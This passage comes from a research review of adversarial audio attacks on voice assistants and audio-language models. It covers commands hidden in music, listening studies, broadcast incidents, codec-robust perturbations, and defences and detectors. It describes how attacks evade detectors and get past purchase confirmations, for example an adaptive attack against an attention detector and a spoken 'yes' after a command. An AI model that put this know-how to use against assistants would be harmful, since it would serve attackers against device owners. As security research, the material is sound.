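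Wang and colleagues also cite over-the-air attacks on audio-language models, but consider the results hard to compare because the physical conditions vary so much. They add that few studies follow an attack from the original sound to an action with real consequences. For altered music, the missing experiment is to play a song in a room while a user speaks over it and record what a complete assistant does.

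### Attempts to stop the attacks

Chen and colleagues tried several defences against AudioHijack. The first was to warn the model about hidden instructions and give it examples, which lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Similarly, when Sadasivan and colleagues told Qwen2-Audio to ignore background noise, the recorded noise still made it generate "Hey Qwen" every time.

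Next, Chen and colleagues asked the model to check whether its reply matched the user's request. This check detected only 28% of attacks and falsely flagged 4% of ordinary recordings. It rarely caught replies that refused the request or said there was no audio, since an honest reply can look identical. It caught openly malicious replies more often.

One detector hid part of the audio from the model to see whether its predictions changed. At the setting where the miss and false-alarm rates were equal, both were between 21% and 36%. Another detector resampled or filtered the audio and then compared the model's predictions, but it did little better than chance.

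By contrast, Sadasivan and colleagues stopped their attack with simple processing. The recorded noise failed after every change they tried to the sampling rate, after full-strength noise reduction, and after compression with a neural codec. The original file still worked after small changes to the sampling rate, so playback had apparently made the signal less tolerant of further distortion. A defence that works against sound from a loudspeaker may therefore fail against an uploaded file. The researchers warn that attackers could also include such processing in their search for effective noise.

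Sadasivan and colleagues tested whether the attack still worked after processing, while Chen and colleagues tested whether processing could reveal the attack. Chen and colleagues suggest that their detector failed because ordinary distortions do not effectively remove the reverberation-like changes.

Their most successful detector looked for the unusual attention that AudioHijack creates. It found 93% of altered recordings, and 98% of its alarms were correct. It needs access to the model's internal calculations, so the company running the model would have to install it. Attacks would also be much rarer in use than in a test. If half the test recordings were altered, the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of the ordinary ones. At that rate, if one recording in every thousand were altered, only about one alarm in 20 would be correct.

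An attacker who knows about the detector can also reduce how strongly the altered recording draws the model's attention. When Chen and colleagues did this, the detector found only 69% of altered recordings, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points.

To defend against instructions that overlap with speech, *Piggybacking on Perception* proposes separating the sound into its sources and checking them for consistency. This reduced successful attacks more than written warnings did, but it produced more false alarms when many people were talking.

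## What listeners notice in the altered music

Unlike the AudioHijack researchers, several earlier groups asked people what they heard. Many listeners noticed noise or distortion, but almost none could make out a command.

### Hiding the perturbation below the hearing threshold

Every pitch has a level below which people cannot hear it, even in silence. A louder sound raises that threshold for sounds close to it in pitch. A 1 kHz tone at 60 dB, for example, can hide quieter tones at nearby frequencies that people would otherwise hear. Lea Schönherr explained in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *How voice assistants follow inaudible commands* (2019) that while the ear is processing a sound at one frequency, people cannot hear other quiet sounds for a few milliseconds.

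MP3 compression depends on this effect. The encoder divides music into short windows and frequency bands, estimates the hearing threshold in each, and discards detail that listeners would not hear. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2019) uses the same thresholds to decide where to hide the perturbation in an attack on Kaldi. A setting, λ, lets the perturbation exceed the threshold by a chosen number of decibels, because a strict limit makes the command harder to embed. The method also places the command in the part of the recording where the change should be hardest to hear.

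Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, turned the threshold into a penalty:

masking penalty = the average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

Here p(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k, in decibels, and θ(k) is the threshold that the original recording creates there. A perturbation below the threshold adds no penalty, even if it has a lot of energy. The standard formula penalizes only the size of the perturbation, whether or not the recording masks it. Trying from the start to both fool the recognizer, a neural network called Lingvo, and stay under the threshold proved difficult. The search therefore starts with a small perturbation that fools Lingvo, then reshapes it to fit under the threshold.

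### Listening tests of masked perturbations

Schönherr and colleagues tested whether people could understand the hidden text. They put 22 listeners in a soundproofed chamber with headphones and asked them to type out 21 recordings, which they could replay as often as they liked. The listeners got 12.59% of the words wrong in unaltered speech and 12.61% in altered speech. Measured against the hidden text, their answers had an error rate far above 100%, which is possible because extra words also count as errors. The only words that matched the hidden text were short, common ones such as "is" and "the" that were also in the original speech.

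This is a demanding test, since few people at home listen so closely. But all the recordings were speech, and typing the real words may have distracted listeners from any hidden ones. None of the listeners was a native English speaker, which may also have made faint English words harder to catch.

A separate test of sound quality used nine recordings, three each of speech, music and birdsong. Thirty people compared altered versions with the original and rated each from 0 to 100, but the researchers excluded three of them for unreliable ratings. Listeners rated the versions made with hearing thresholds significantly higher than those made without. They still usually preferred the original, and only one altered recording, of birdsong, often scored close to it. Schönherr and colleagues point out that a victim would not have the original for comparison.

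Qin and colleagues ran three listening experiments with audiobook recordings. They recruited 80 people online, asked them to wear headphones, and excluded three who failed simple check questions. Some participants judged single clips for background noise. Others heard pairs and either chose the more natural clip or decided whether the two were identical. The researchers later repeated the experiments with audio designed to work in simulated rooms.

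| Recording | Heard noise | Chose the original as more natural | Judged identical to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Made for use as a file** | | | |
| Unaltered | 19% | – | 85% |
| Altered, with masking | 23% | 66% | 76% |
| Altered, without masking | 66% | 82% | 24% |
| **Made for simulated rooms** | | | |
| Unaltered | 6% | – | – |
| Altered, with masking | 83% | 89% | 29% |
| Altered, without masking | 100% | 97% | 5% |

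Masking hid the changes very well in audio files. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, although people could still detect some changes when they could compare the audio with the original. The room versions needed a much stronger perturbation, which masking could no longer hide from most listeners. They worked against the recognizer about half the time in simulated rooms, but Qin and colleagues did not play them through a real loudspeaker.

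The unaltered recordings matter because some people report noise in almost anything. Psychologists allow for this with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share who hear noise in altered audio) − z(share who hear noise in unaltered audio)

The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means listeners cannot tell the two kinds of audio apart. In these results, d′ is about 0.1 for the masked files and 2.5 for the masked room versions.

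The share of people who heard noise in unaltered speech fell from 19% in the first set of experiments to 6% in the second. Qin and colleagues suggest this happened because clean clips sounded cleaner beside obviously noisy ones. They also found that participants became about 3% better at spotting altered audio in the second half of a session. People can therefore judge the same clip differently depending on what they have just heard.

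### Noise in the CommanderSong clips

Yuan and colleagues paid 204 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to listen to 26 altered songs. Each clip lasted about 20 seconds, and the command took up four or five seconds in the middle. The researchers asked whether participants had heard the song before and whether anything was abnormal. The possible answers were "no", "not sure", "noisy" and "words different than lyrics". Anyone who chose the last answer had to write down the words.

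Twenty of the clips were made to be fed to the recognizer as files. Among these, on average, 15% of listeners noticed something abnormal in the soft songs, 23% in rap, 26% in popular songs and 28% in rock. The other six clips were made to be played over the air, which requires much stronger perturbations, and about 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal in them. Nobody identified a word of any command.

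The file and playback clips used different songs, which could explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain much of it, because the playback clips ranged from 59% to 68% and the highest figure for any file clip was 41%.

About 40% of listeners attributed the noise in the playback clips to a loudspeaker or thought it sounded like a radio. Only 2.2% thought it came from the song itself, and fewer than 1% thought they heard words other than the lyrics. Yakura and Sakuma later cited the 2.2% as the share who realized that the lyrics had changed, but it covers only where listeners thought the noise came from. The low figure helps an attacker, because people who blame their equipment have little reason to suspect a command.

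The survey did not include unaltered songs, so the share of listeners who would have found the originals abnormal is unknown. If that share were 19%, the file versions would be nearly undetectable, but if it were 6%, listeners would be noticing many of the alterations. The share who found the playback versions abnormal is well above both figures, which come from speech recordings and are only a rough guide.

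Recognizing the song made little difference on average. Across the 20 file clips, the correlation between the share of people who knew the song and the share who noticed something was about 0.2. Three-quarters of participants had heard "Lose Yourself" and 14% found its altered version abnormal, while 14% had heard "Gold" and 41% noticed something in it.

Participants may also not have listened carefully. Playing all 26 of the 20-second clips in full would take 8 minutes and 40 seconds, but Yuan and colleagues report that the whole survey took about five to six minutes. Many participants must have skipped parts of clips, possibly including the altered sections. They were paid 30 cents if they passed an attention check, which gave them little incentive to play each clip to the end.

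### Recognizing a command

Devil's Whisper, by Chen and colleagues, compared its altered songs with a synthesized voice mixed into the same music. It recruited listeners on Mechanical Turk and kept 70 of 120 questionnaires after checking whether participants could write down a clearly spoken number at the end. Listeners judged whether each clip sounded like a weird song, and they could play it twice.

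The researchers counted a command as recognized only if a listener identified more than half of its words.

| Target | Altered song: normal | Altered song: noise | Altered song: talking | Altered song: command recognized after one / two hearings | Simple mix: talking | Simple mix: command recognized after one / two hearings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 14.3% | 74.3% | 11.4% | 0% / 0% | 90.0% | 37.1% / 64.3% |
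| Google Home | 14.3% | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0% / 1.4% | 95.7% | 61.4% / 77.1% |
| Microsoft Cortana | 15.7% | 64.3% | 20.0% | 0% / 1.4% | 95.7% | 31.4% / 54.3% |
| Amazon Echo | 25.7% | 61.4% | 12.9% | 0% / 2.9% | 94.3% | 41.4% / 62.9% |
| Average | 17.5% | 66.4% | 16.1% | 0% / 1.4% | 93.9% | 42.9% / 64.7% |

More than four in five answers reported noise or talking in the altered songs, so the songs did not pass as normal music. They still hid the words of the commands well. The percentages for each device are all multiples of 1/70, so each device's figures probably summarize 70 answers. If so, only four of 280 answers identified most of a command after two hearings.

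The test used only simple mixes that triggered the devices about as often as the altered songs, and most of these mixes needed a much louder voice to do so. The comparison is fair for an attacker choosing between two equally effective methods, but it shows less about how audible a voice and a computed perturbation would be at the same strength.

The recognition rule also favored the attack. A listener who heard only "Okay Google" in "Okay Google, turn off the light" would have identified two of six words, which counts as failing to recognize the command. Yet someone who hears an assistant's wake word in a song has good reason to be suspicious. The 16.1% who heard talking may include such people, but Chen and colleagues do not report which words they heard.

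Yakura and Sakuma tested the six clips that had succeeded every time they were played, with 25 listeners for each clip. After the first hearing, they asked whether anything sounded abnormal. They then told listeners that the clip contained a voice and asked them to write down any words they heard on a second hearing. Before the third hearing, they gave them a list of eight phrases and asked which one was in the clip.

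| Clip | SNR | Heard something abnormal | Wrote down the phrase | Chose the right phrase | Chose a wrong phrase | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach, "hello world" | 9.3 dB | 36% | 0% | 4% | 28% | 68% |
| Bach, "open the door" | 5.3 dB | 56% | 0% | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| Bach, "ok google" | 0.2 dB | 48% | 0% | 4% | 24% | 72% |
| Owl City, "hello world" | 11.8 dB | 32% | 0% | 4% | 28% | 68% |
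| Owl City, "open the door" | 13.4 dB | 44% | 0% | 8% | 16% | 76% |
| Owl City, "ok google" | 2.6 dB | 48% | 0% | 0% | 32% | 68% |

Converted to counts, these figures give 46 choices across the six clips, of which six were correct. That is 13%, about the same as the 12.5% expected from random guessing among eight phrases. Listeners seem to have learned nothing useful from the sound, even though the correct phrase was among their options. This is the best evidence that a playback version can hide its words, because listeners knew there was something to find.

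Listeners' comments described fuzzy or highly compressed music, birds in the background, and a bad Skype connection, which helps explain why nobody suspected a command. Between a third and a half of listeners noticed something, so Yakura and Sakuma go too far in concluding that the clips are almost unnoticeable, though that is a reasonable description of the hidden phrases.

All three music studies report that nobody recognized a command on first hearing, but their samples are too small to show that nobody would. If none of n listeners recognizes a command, the true share who would could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That is 1.5% for 204 listeners, 4% for 70 and 12% for 25. A recognition rate of one in 100 may not matter in an attack on a single home, but in an audience of a million it would mean 10,000 people who could raise the alarm.

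### What SNR misses

In some of these tests, more people generally noticed the altered music when the SNR was lower. Yuan and colleagues' playback versions had much lower ratios than their file versions, and many more people noticed them. But in Yakura and Sakuma's tests, the faintest perturbation, at 13.4 dB, bothered more people than those at 9.3 and 11.8 dB. Similarly, more people noticed the change at 5.3 dB than at 0.2 dB, where the perturbation was almost as powerful as the music.

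Some of these reversals could be due to chance. With 25 listeners for each clip, the difference between 48% and 56% is two people. Still, the pattern suggests that SNR doesn't closely measure audibility, because the perturbation at 0.2 dB had more than three times as much power relative to the music as the one at 5.3 dB.

Schönherr and colleagues found a similar mismatch between SNR and listeners' ratings. Perturbations that could exceed the hearing threshold by 20 dB had an average SNR of 21.8 dB, while those that had to stay within it averaged 19.4 dB. Listeners nevertheless rated the versions with the stricter limit slightly higher. The difference in ratings was not significant, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with masking, because extra energy below the threshold lowers the SNR without making the music sound noisier.

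Recognition depends even more on the kind of sound. When Chen and colleagues hid "take a picture" in a song, nobody identified it, but many listeners did when a synthesized voice speaking the command was simply mixed with music at a similar signal-to-noise ratio. A synthesized voice has the rhythm and pitch of speech, which help people separate it from music. The search for a hidden version keeps mainly the features the recognizer uses, and much of that sounds like noise to a person.

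SNR is an even poorer guide when comparing studies. The Devil's Whisper songs compared with simple mixes averaged about 11 dB, and about 82% of survey answers reported noise or talking. But Yuan and colleagues found that 65% noticed something at less than 2 dB. The questions probably explain part of the difference, since people asked whether a song is weird may listen for reasons to say yes.

### Which songs hide commands well

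The CommanderSong survey suggests that soft music hides commands best, but the average for each genre covers only five songs, and results vary widely within a genre. Among the soft songs, 6% of listeners noticed something in "Castle in the Sky" and 33% did in "Mariage D'amour". For the rock songs, the share ranged from 9% to 41%, so a well-chosen rock song could hide a command better than most of the soft ones.

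Chen and colleagues got different results with many of the same songs. They rejected five carriers because the changes were easier to hear, and four of these were soft songs and one was a popular song. Their perturbations were stronger than those in the file versions of CommanderSong, and a quiet song has less sound to cover a strong perturbation. Soft music may therefore be a good carrier for faint changes but not for changes strong enough to survive playback.

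The researchers also tried other sounds, including an ambulance siren and a passing train, but songs worked best overall. They tested all 20 CommanderSong carriers and sorted them into songs that hid a command easily, songs that carried one easily but noticeably, and songs in which it was hard to place a command at all. The researchers and their colleagues judged for themselves how noticeable the commands were.

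Chen and colleagues then asked 20 students to listen to the working clips from the Billboard Top 100 trial and report any commands they recognized. In that trial, between 56 and 60 songs had carried each command as an audio file. The researchers sorted the 100 songs into the same three groups but do not report how many commands the students recognized or how many songs belonged in each group. At most 56 to 60 songs therefore hid a given command well. Each clip was only three seconds long, so the students did not hear the altered part surrounded by ordinary music.

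Schönherr and colleagues recommend music or birdsong instead of speech, because an attack on speech also has to hide the original words from the recognizer and usually needs a stronger perturbation. Yakura and Sakuma also suggest birdsong, partly because listeners had mistaken the perturbation for birds. Both suggestions concern what people notice, but in the *Imperio* playback tests, commands hidden in speech worked more often than those hidden in music or birdsong, so an attacker may have to choose between concealment and reliability.

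In later work, researchers kept looking for better carriers and methods. *EvilHarmony*, an attack on commercial recognizers, hides commands in speech as well as music, including a recording of two people debating. It includes listening studies of both physical attacks and audio files.

### Knowing the command

Devil's Whisper warns that its hidden commands become easier to understand once a listener has been told what they are, so it suggests playing the samples to people who know nothing about the research. People pick words out of unclear sound more easily when they expect them, so a demonstration with the command printed beside it makes the attack seem more obvious than it would to a victim.

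The same effect makes researchers poor judges of their own songs. Chen and colleagues knew the hidden commands when they rejected five carriers as less stealthy, so they may have discarded some whose commands an uninformed listener would have missed. They avoided this problem in their survey by recruiting people who did not know the commands.

None of the music studies directly measured whether knowing the command helps people hear it. Yakura and Sakuma came closest, but their listeners saw eight possible phrases and never learned which one was correct. A direct test would tell people the command and then play them the altered song and the original in random order. The original is needed because people who expect to hear "open the door" may also hear it in music that does not contain it.

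A second hearing can help listeners recognize a command, even without a hint. In the simple mixes, average recognition rose from 42.9% to 64.7% on the second hearing. Far fewer people recognized the commands in the altered songs, but those who did all needed the second hearing. Repeating a command several times in one song therefore also gives the listener more chances to recognize it.

### From online surveys to a room with a loudspeaker

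The online participants heard the altered clips on their own equipment, at a volume they chose, and nobody checked whether the clips would have triggered an assistant under those conditions. Chen and colleagues usually placed the loudspeaker close to the commercial devices they were trying to trigger. A person across the room would hear the same song with more echoes and background noise.

The music should still partly mask the perturbation when both are played in a room. They come from the same loudspeaker and follow the same paths, so the room strengthens or weakens them alike at any given frequency. Qin and colleagues therefore calculated the masking threshold from the clean recording instead of recalculating it for every room. This is only an approximation, because the sound that masks a perturbation may differ slightly from it in pitch, and a room or a cheap loudspeaker can weaken one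 more than the other.

Volume can also change what people notice. Turning up the song raises the perturbation by the same amount, but the threshold of hearing in quiet does not change. A faint sound in a pause may be inaudible on a laptop at low volume but clear on a loudspeaker turned up for a party. The guests' talking could still mask it.

The surveys are probably a stricter test than ordinary listening in one respect, because every participant had to look for something odd and some of the questions mentioned noise or unexpected words. Someone cooking dinner with the radio on has no such prompt. But people at home may know a song well from playing it many times, while on average only about a fifth of participants had heard the songs that Yuan and colleagues used for their playback versions.

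The surveys also left out the assistant's response. When a device lights up, turns off a lamp or announces a call, it gives the owner a clue, however well the music masks the command. It may also repeat the command aloud, which would make the hidden words easier to hear the next time the song plays. An experiment closer to a real attack would play original and altered songs to people busy with something else, in a room where the altered songs trigger a working assistant, and ask them afterwards what they noticed.

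## Radio, television and streaming as delivery routes

Researchers who tested altered songs usually used their own loudspeaker and chose where to put it. An attacker who wants to reach strangers needs a broadcaster or streaming service to carry the song and the listeners' own equipment to play it near a suitable device. A few researchers have tested parts of this route. Ordinary broadcasts have also triggered voice assistants in people's homes, but with plain speech instead of hidden commands.

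### The YouTube and FM tests

Yuan and colleagues claimed that altered songs could spread through YouTube and radio and affect millions of people. They supported this with two small demonstrations.

For the YouTube test, they repeated a five-second clip carrying the command "open the door" four times to fill about 20 seconds, and turned it into a video. They then played the video from a desktop computer through a Bose loudspeaker near an LG phone running iFLYTEK Input, the dictation app from their transfer tests. The app recognized the command at distances of up to half a metre.

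To test delivery by radio, Yuan and colleagues imitated a station, broadcasting a song with a hidden command from a software-defined radio, a small transmitter controlled by a computer. An ordinary radio picked up the song and played it to an iPhone, a Huawei phone and a Xiaomi phone, each running iFLYTEK Input inside the messaging app WeChat. The researchers write that iFLYTEK Input always recognized the command, but they do not report the number of plays or the distance between the radio and the phones.

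Both tests used an easy command that had already scored 100% on this app. As in the transfer tests, the song needed no wake word and only had to make the words appear on a screen. The app also had four chances in the video, and Yuan and colleagues do not say how many of the four copies it recognized. They also do not state that the computer streamed the clip back from YouTube, though that is the natural reading.

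The claim about millions of people rests on the popularity of apps that use iFLYTEK's recognizer, such as WeChat, which had 963 million users. But the song could affect a user only if dictation was on while it played nearby, and the likely result would be a few stray words in a message. The tests support the narrower conclusion that a hidden command can survive FM transmission and probably distribution through YouTube.

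Yakura and Sakuma's radio test is better evidence on FM because they counted the plays. Their six selected clips never failed, but they too did not test a working assistant.

### Broadcasts that set off real devices

Plain speech from a television or radio can reach voice assistants in homes. The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017) recalls an early example from 2014, when people blamed a Microsoft commercial for switching on Xbox consoles across the United States. The commercial showed the actor Aaron Paul demonstrating the console's voice control, and viewers' own consoles reportedly started the game Titanfall.

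In early 2016, the American radio network NPR ran a story about Alexa. A listener, Roy Hagar, wrote in to say that the story had made his Alexa reset his thermostat to 70 degrees, according to NPR's *Listen Up* (2016). Brueck (2016) reported in *Listening To NPR Drives The Amazon Echo Insane* that other listeners' devices had responded too.

The best-known case began when a six-year-old girl in Texas ordered a $160 dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through her parents' Echo. In January 2017, a San Diego television station covered the story, and the presenter Jim Patton said he loved the little girl saying "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse". Viewers complained that their devices had then tried to order one. Patton's remark was not phrased as a request, so the devices must have either transcribed "ordered" as "order" or treated the statement as a command.

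Accounts conflict on whether any dollhouse orders went through. Hackett (2017), in *Amazon Echo's Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy*, reports that "a handful" of people said their devices had tried to buy the toys, and that Patton did not think any of the purchases went through. iTech Post's *Alexa Went On A Dollhouse Shopping Spree After Hearing "Command"* (2017), reproduced in the AI Incident Database, claims that viewers received dollhouses. Patton's account is probably more reliable, since his station had received the complaints. Amazon enabled voice purchasing by default at the time, and owners could add a four-digit code.

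Three months later, Burger King ran a television advertisement designed to trigger viewers' devices. An actor dressed as an employee asked, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" The question was meant to make a Google Home read out the first line of Wikipedia's article on the burger. *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission* (Kell, 2017) described the advertisement on the day it launched.

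About three hours after the launch, the devices still lit up but no longer answered, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *New Burger King ad triggers viewers Google Home devices* (2017). That evening, Burger King broadcast versions with altered sound during two late-night shows and claimed that they triggered the speakers "100%", but gave no measurements. Meanwhile, Wikipedia users had edited the article to list cyanide among the ingredients. Anyone able to edit the page could influence what the devices said without being involved in the broadcast.

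In October 2017, a British viewer's Echo Dot responded to an Amazon advertisement in which a man asked Alexa to reorder cat food. The viewer complained that the advertisement was socially irresponsible, according to BBC News' *Amazon Echo Dot ad cleared over cat food order*. Amazon said it had marked the advertisement so that devices would ignore it, and that it automatically cancelled unconfirmed purchases. But it acknowledged that the device had placed an order, which the customer immediately cancelled, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Britain's advertising regulator, the ASA, accepted that the Echo had initiated an order but rejected the complaint, partly because a purchase required confirmation.

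These cases show that a broadcast can start a task on strangers' devices, at whatever volume and distance their owners use. They do not show how often this happens, because nobody counted the devices that picked up the same words without responding. The broadcasts also used clear speech, which the Devil's Whisper tests showed is much easier to recognize than a command hidden in music.

### What compression removes

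Streaming services normally convert uploaded audio to a compressed format such as AAC or MP3. This hinders an attacker because the encoder removes much of the sound below the hearing threshold, including any perturbation hidden there.

*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* cites Andronic and colleagues' finding that MP3 compression removed perturbations designed for DeepSpeech. The paper tested two kinds of perturbation against audio-language models, counting an attack as successful if the model's reply contained the target text. One kind changed the sound wave directly, as most earlier attacks had. It succeeded in at most 26% of cases at any level of compression, even when the search for the perturbation took compression into account.

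The other kind changed the sound's representation inside a neural codec, a compression program based on a neural network. It succeeded in 85.5% of cases on average after moderate compression with Opus, a format common in messaging apps. In one comparison, it also succeeded in 74% to 90% of cases after MP3 compression, which the search had not included. Commands survived AAC compression much better in music than in speech.

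The difference seems to come from the frequencies at which each perturbation has its energy. The more durable kind had 88.4% of its energy below 4 kHz, where encoders keep the most detail, while the ordinary kind spread into higher frequencies, which encoders discard. Compression therefore defeats many perturbations, but a streaming service cannot rely on it to remove them all.

These experiments covered only digital delivery. When a song is streamed to someone's living room, the perturbation has to survive compression and then distortion from the room. A perturbation that survives each separately may be too degraded to work after both.

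*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* states that no earlier attack had been shown to survive compression. Yuan and colleagues' YouTube clip is a possible exception, although they did not compare formats or measure how much compression the command could withstand. If the clip did pass through YouTube, the command may have survived because the perturbation was strong. In the playback songs for which Yuan and colleagues reported signal-to-noise ratios, the perturbation had about 70% of the music's power, too much for an encoder to discard as inaudible.

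### An Echo that obeyed its own loudspeaker

If an assistant plays the song itself, the attacker doesn't need another loudspeaker nearby. *Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) found that an Amazon Echo would carry out commands in audio it was playing. When the Echo detected its wake word, it lowered the volume but kept playing, so the rest of the command could still reach the microphone.

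Researchers identified two ways to deliver commands to an Amazon Echo. A remote attacker could publish a radio skill, and its station would play the commands once a listener opened the skill. Someone near the Echo could instead connect a phone or computer to it by Bluetooth. The radio route could reach many devices at once, but Amazon offered radio skills only in the United States, so the researchers measured success over Bluetooth.

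The main tests used plain synthesized speech on a third-generation Echo Dot, with each command played about 12 times in each position. With the most effective voice, "turn off the light" worked in about 30% to 40% of plays when the Echo stood in the open, and in 80% to 90% when nearby objects reflected the sound back. Dialling a ten-digit number never worked with any of the three best voices, because the Echo turned down the volume before the number finished playing.

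Esposito and colleagues then found a flaw that kept the volume up. With its help, they tested more serious actions on their own accounts:

| Action | Successful attempts | Did the Echo ask for confirmation? |
|---|---|---|
| Control lights | 14 of 15 | Sometimes |
| Call a phone number | 11 of 15 | Yes |
| Buy an item | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| Change a linked calendar | 8 of 9 | Sometimes |

In one of the five purchases, the Echo bought the wrong product. Across all four actions, 38 of 44 attempts (86%) succeeded. The 99% success rate in the abstract of *Alexa versus Alexa* applies only to attacks that use the volume flaw when there are objects close to the Echo.

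The researchers got past the requests for confirmation by playing a spoken "yes" after the command. Asking for confirmation therefore protects well against a news presenter's chance remark but less well against audio that includes a reply. To use this method in a song, an attacker would have to hide both the command and the "yes", and the Echo would have to recognize both.

The volume flaw worked over Bluetooth but not with the radio skill, so the results in the table do not show what a radio station could have done. Without the flaw, short commands would have been more realistic than purchases or phone calls.

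#### Altered songs on the same device

When Esposito and colleagues tested their method with plain speech in three households, everyone in the same room as the Echo heard the command, so they also tried songs altered with the software from Devil's Whisper.

At the software's standard setting, none of these songs woke the Echo when it played them itself, and only 3% did when another loudspeaker played them close by. A stronger perturbation raised the success rate from the separate loudspeaker to 83.5%, but still none woke the Echo when it played them itself. This suggests that waking the Echo through its own loudspeaker is much harder than through a separate one.

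Some songs did work with even stronger perturbations. The researchers tested five songs at four strengths, with objects close to the Echo. In the best combinations of song and strength, 2% of the altered versions made the Echo carry out "turn off the light" at least once. The average across all 20 combinations was 0.4%, and three of the five songs never produced a complete command. When the researchers replayed versions of the two songs that had worked, those versions succeeded about 15% of the time.

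The 15% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can test many versions and keep the best, but one success in about seven plays is still unreliable. The complete commands also depended on the volume flaw, so they are not evidence that a radio station could have delivered them. Esposito and colleagues concluded that an attacker could not rely on altered songs and would have to use audible speech, perhaps at night.

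They reported the problems to Amazon in January 2021, and Amazon rated them medium severity. In March 2022, Amazon told the security news site Threatpost that it had fixed the "remote self-wake issue" involving skills that used long silences. It is unclear from the statement whether an Echo would still obey a command in other audio it plays.

### What a streamed song has to get through

No experiment has tested the whole attack, from uploading an altered song to a device carrying out the hidden command in a stranger's home, but results from separate experiments give some idea of what the attack would need to succeed.

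A streaming service first has to accept the recording. YouTube compares uploads with known recordings and might block an altered hit song as a copyright violation, because it would still closely resemble the original. If the song stays online, the hidden command also has to survive compression, which can vary with the service and the listener's quality setting.

The listener has to play the song through a loudspeaker instead of headphones. The equipment can also matter a great deal, as the Google Home results in Devil's Whisper suggest.

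An assistant has to be close enough to the loudspeaker to pick up the hidden command. In KenKu's tests, the average success rate fell from 56% at 10 centimetres to 13% at 1 metre. Many people keep a phone close to a laptop that is playing music, but a smart speaker may be on the other side of the room.

The song also has to reach the right assistant. One with the wake word "Echo" is unlikely to wake a Google Home, or an Amazon device set to "Alexa". The command has to suit the household too, since "open my door" does nothing without a connected lock. The assistant also has to act without asking for a PIN, an unlocked phone or a confirmation that the song cannot supply.

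#### An illustrative calculation

Suppose one million people each play an altered song once, and the service has not blocked it. The two sets of shares below are assumptions, not measurements, and only one set favours the attacker. Each share applies only to the listeners who remain after the previous step.

| Condition | Favourable share | Listeners left | Unfavourable share | Listeners left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
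| The command survives compression | 50% | 500,000 | 10% | 100,000 |
| The song plays through a loudspeaker | 50% | 250,000 | 30% | 30,000 |
| An assistant is close enough | 10% | 25,000 | 2% | 600 |
| The assistant and its wake word match | 30% | 7,500 | 20% | 120 |
| The song triggers the command | 50% | 3,750 | 10% | 12 |
| The action needs no further confirmation | 50% | 1,875 | 50% | 6 |

The final share is the product of the six. In the favourable case:

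0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.001875, or about 0.19%

Only the fifth row is closely based on the experiments. Its favourable figure is similar to the median for the working songs in Devil's Whisper, which was 16 successes in 30 plays at short range. Its unfavourable figure is slightly below KenKu's result at 1 metre, which allowed three plays per command.

The two final figures differ by a factor of about 300, although no single assumption differs by more than a factor of five between the two estimates. Small changes in several assumptions can therefore turn a negligible threat into one that affects thousands of people. Neither figure is a forecast, and a song's potential to reach millions of people is weak evidence of how many devices would carry out the hidden command.

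Playing the song more often improves only some of these odds. If each play has an independent 50% chance of triggering the command, three plays raise the chance of at least one success to about 88%, and the favourable total from 1,875 to about 3,300. Further plays cannot raise the total above 3,750, because they do not give anyone a suitable assistant or remove a request for confirmation.

The conditions are also related, because people who own a smart speaker are more likely to play music on it. The loudspeaker and the microphone are then in the same device. Eight of the 18 Echo owners whom Esposito and colleagues surveyed had used theirs as a Bluetooth speaker. Distance matters less for these listeners, but the low success rates that *Alexa versus Alexa* reports for altered songs apply to them.

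A large audience also makes it more likely that someone will notice. If one listener in a hundred understood the hidden command, those listeners would outnumber the homes in which it worked by more than five to one, even in the favourable case. An attacker targeting a particular household would have a much better chance of success, since they might know which assistant the household uses and where it is placed, but they would not need the mass audience that radio or streaming provides.

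### Evidence of use outside laboratories

None of the broadcast incidents involved altered music. NPR and the San Diego station triggered devices by accident, and Burger King used a command that everyone in the room could hear. Neither the press reports on these incidents nor the studies of altered songs describe a confirmed attack on a real victim using such a song.

The most direct statement on the question came in May 2018 from Nicholas Carlini, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. He said there was no evidence that the techniques had been used outside the laboratory, according to 9to5Google's *Malicious Google Assistant commands can be hidden in music and innocuous-sounding speech*. He thought it might be only a matter of time before someone did so, and he assumed that malicious groups already employed people with his skills. His statement is more than eight years old, so it cannot rule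 out later attacks.

The same article overstates the danger by suggesting that playing the Berkeley group's tracks over the radio or in a podcast could let an attacker take control of a smart home. Carlini and David Wagner had made their audio for DeepSpeech, and it worked only when supplied directly as a file. One example hid "O.K. Google, browse to evil.com" in four seconds of Verdi's Requiem, but it had not been shown to work on Google's assistant.

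The lack of confirmed attacks is weak evidence that none has happened. Someone whose lamp goes out during a song has little reason to suspect the music, and a single failed command may leave no obvious sign. In the household tests of *Alexa versus Alexa*, a malicious skill made the Echo respond slowly and sometimes give the wrong answer. Every participant noticed the delay and blamed a bug, although one restarted the device to be safe.

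Attackers may also have had little reason to use altered songs. Such songs are difficult to make for an unfamiliar device, whether they work depends on a stranger's loudspeaker and room, and many of the commands that need no confirmation do little more than turn off a light or play music. Ordinary speech can also be enough, since Burger King got its response with a single spoken sentence.

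## Tests of defences and re-tests on later systems

Most proposed defences rely on hidden commands being easier to disrupt than ordinary speech. Spoken words usually remain recognizable after some noise or processing, but a command hidden in a song often depends on small details of the sound and is no longer recognized when they change.

### Added noise, downsampling and smoothing

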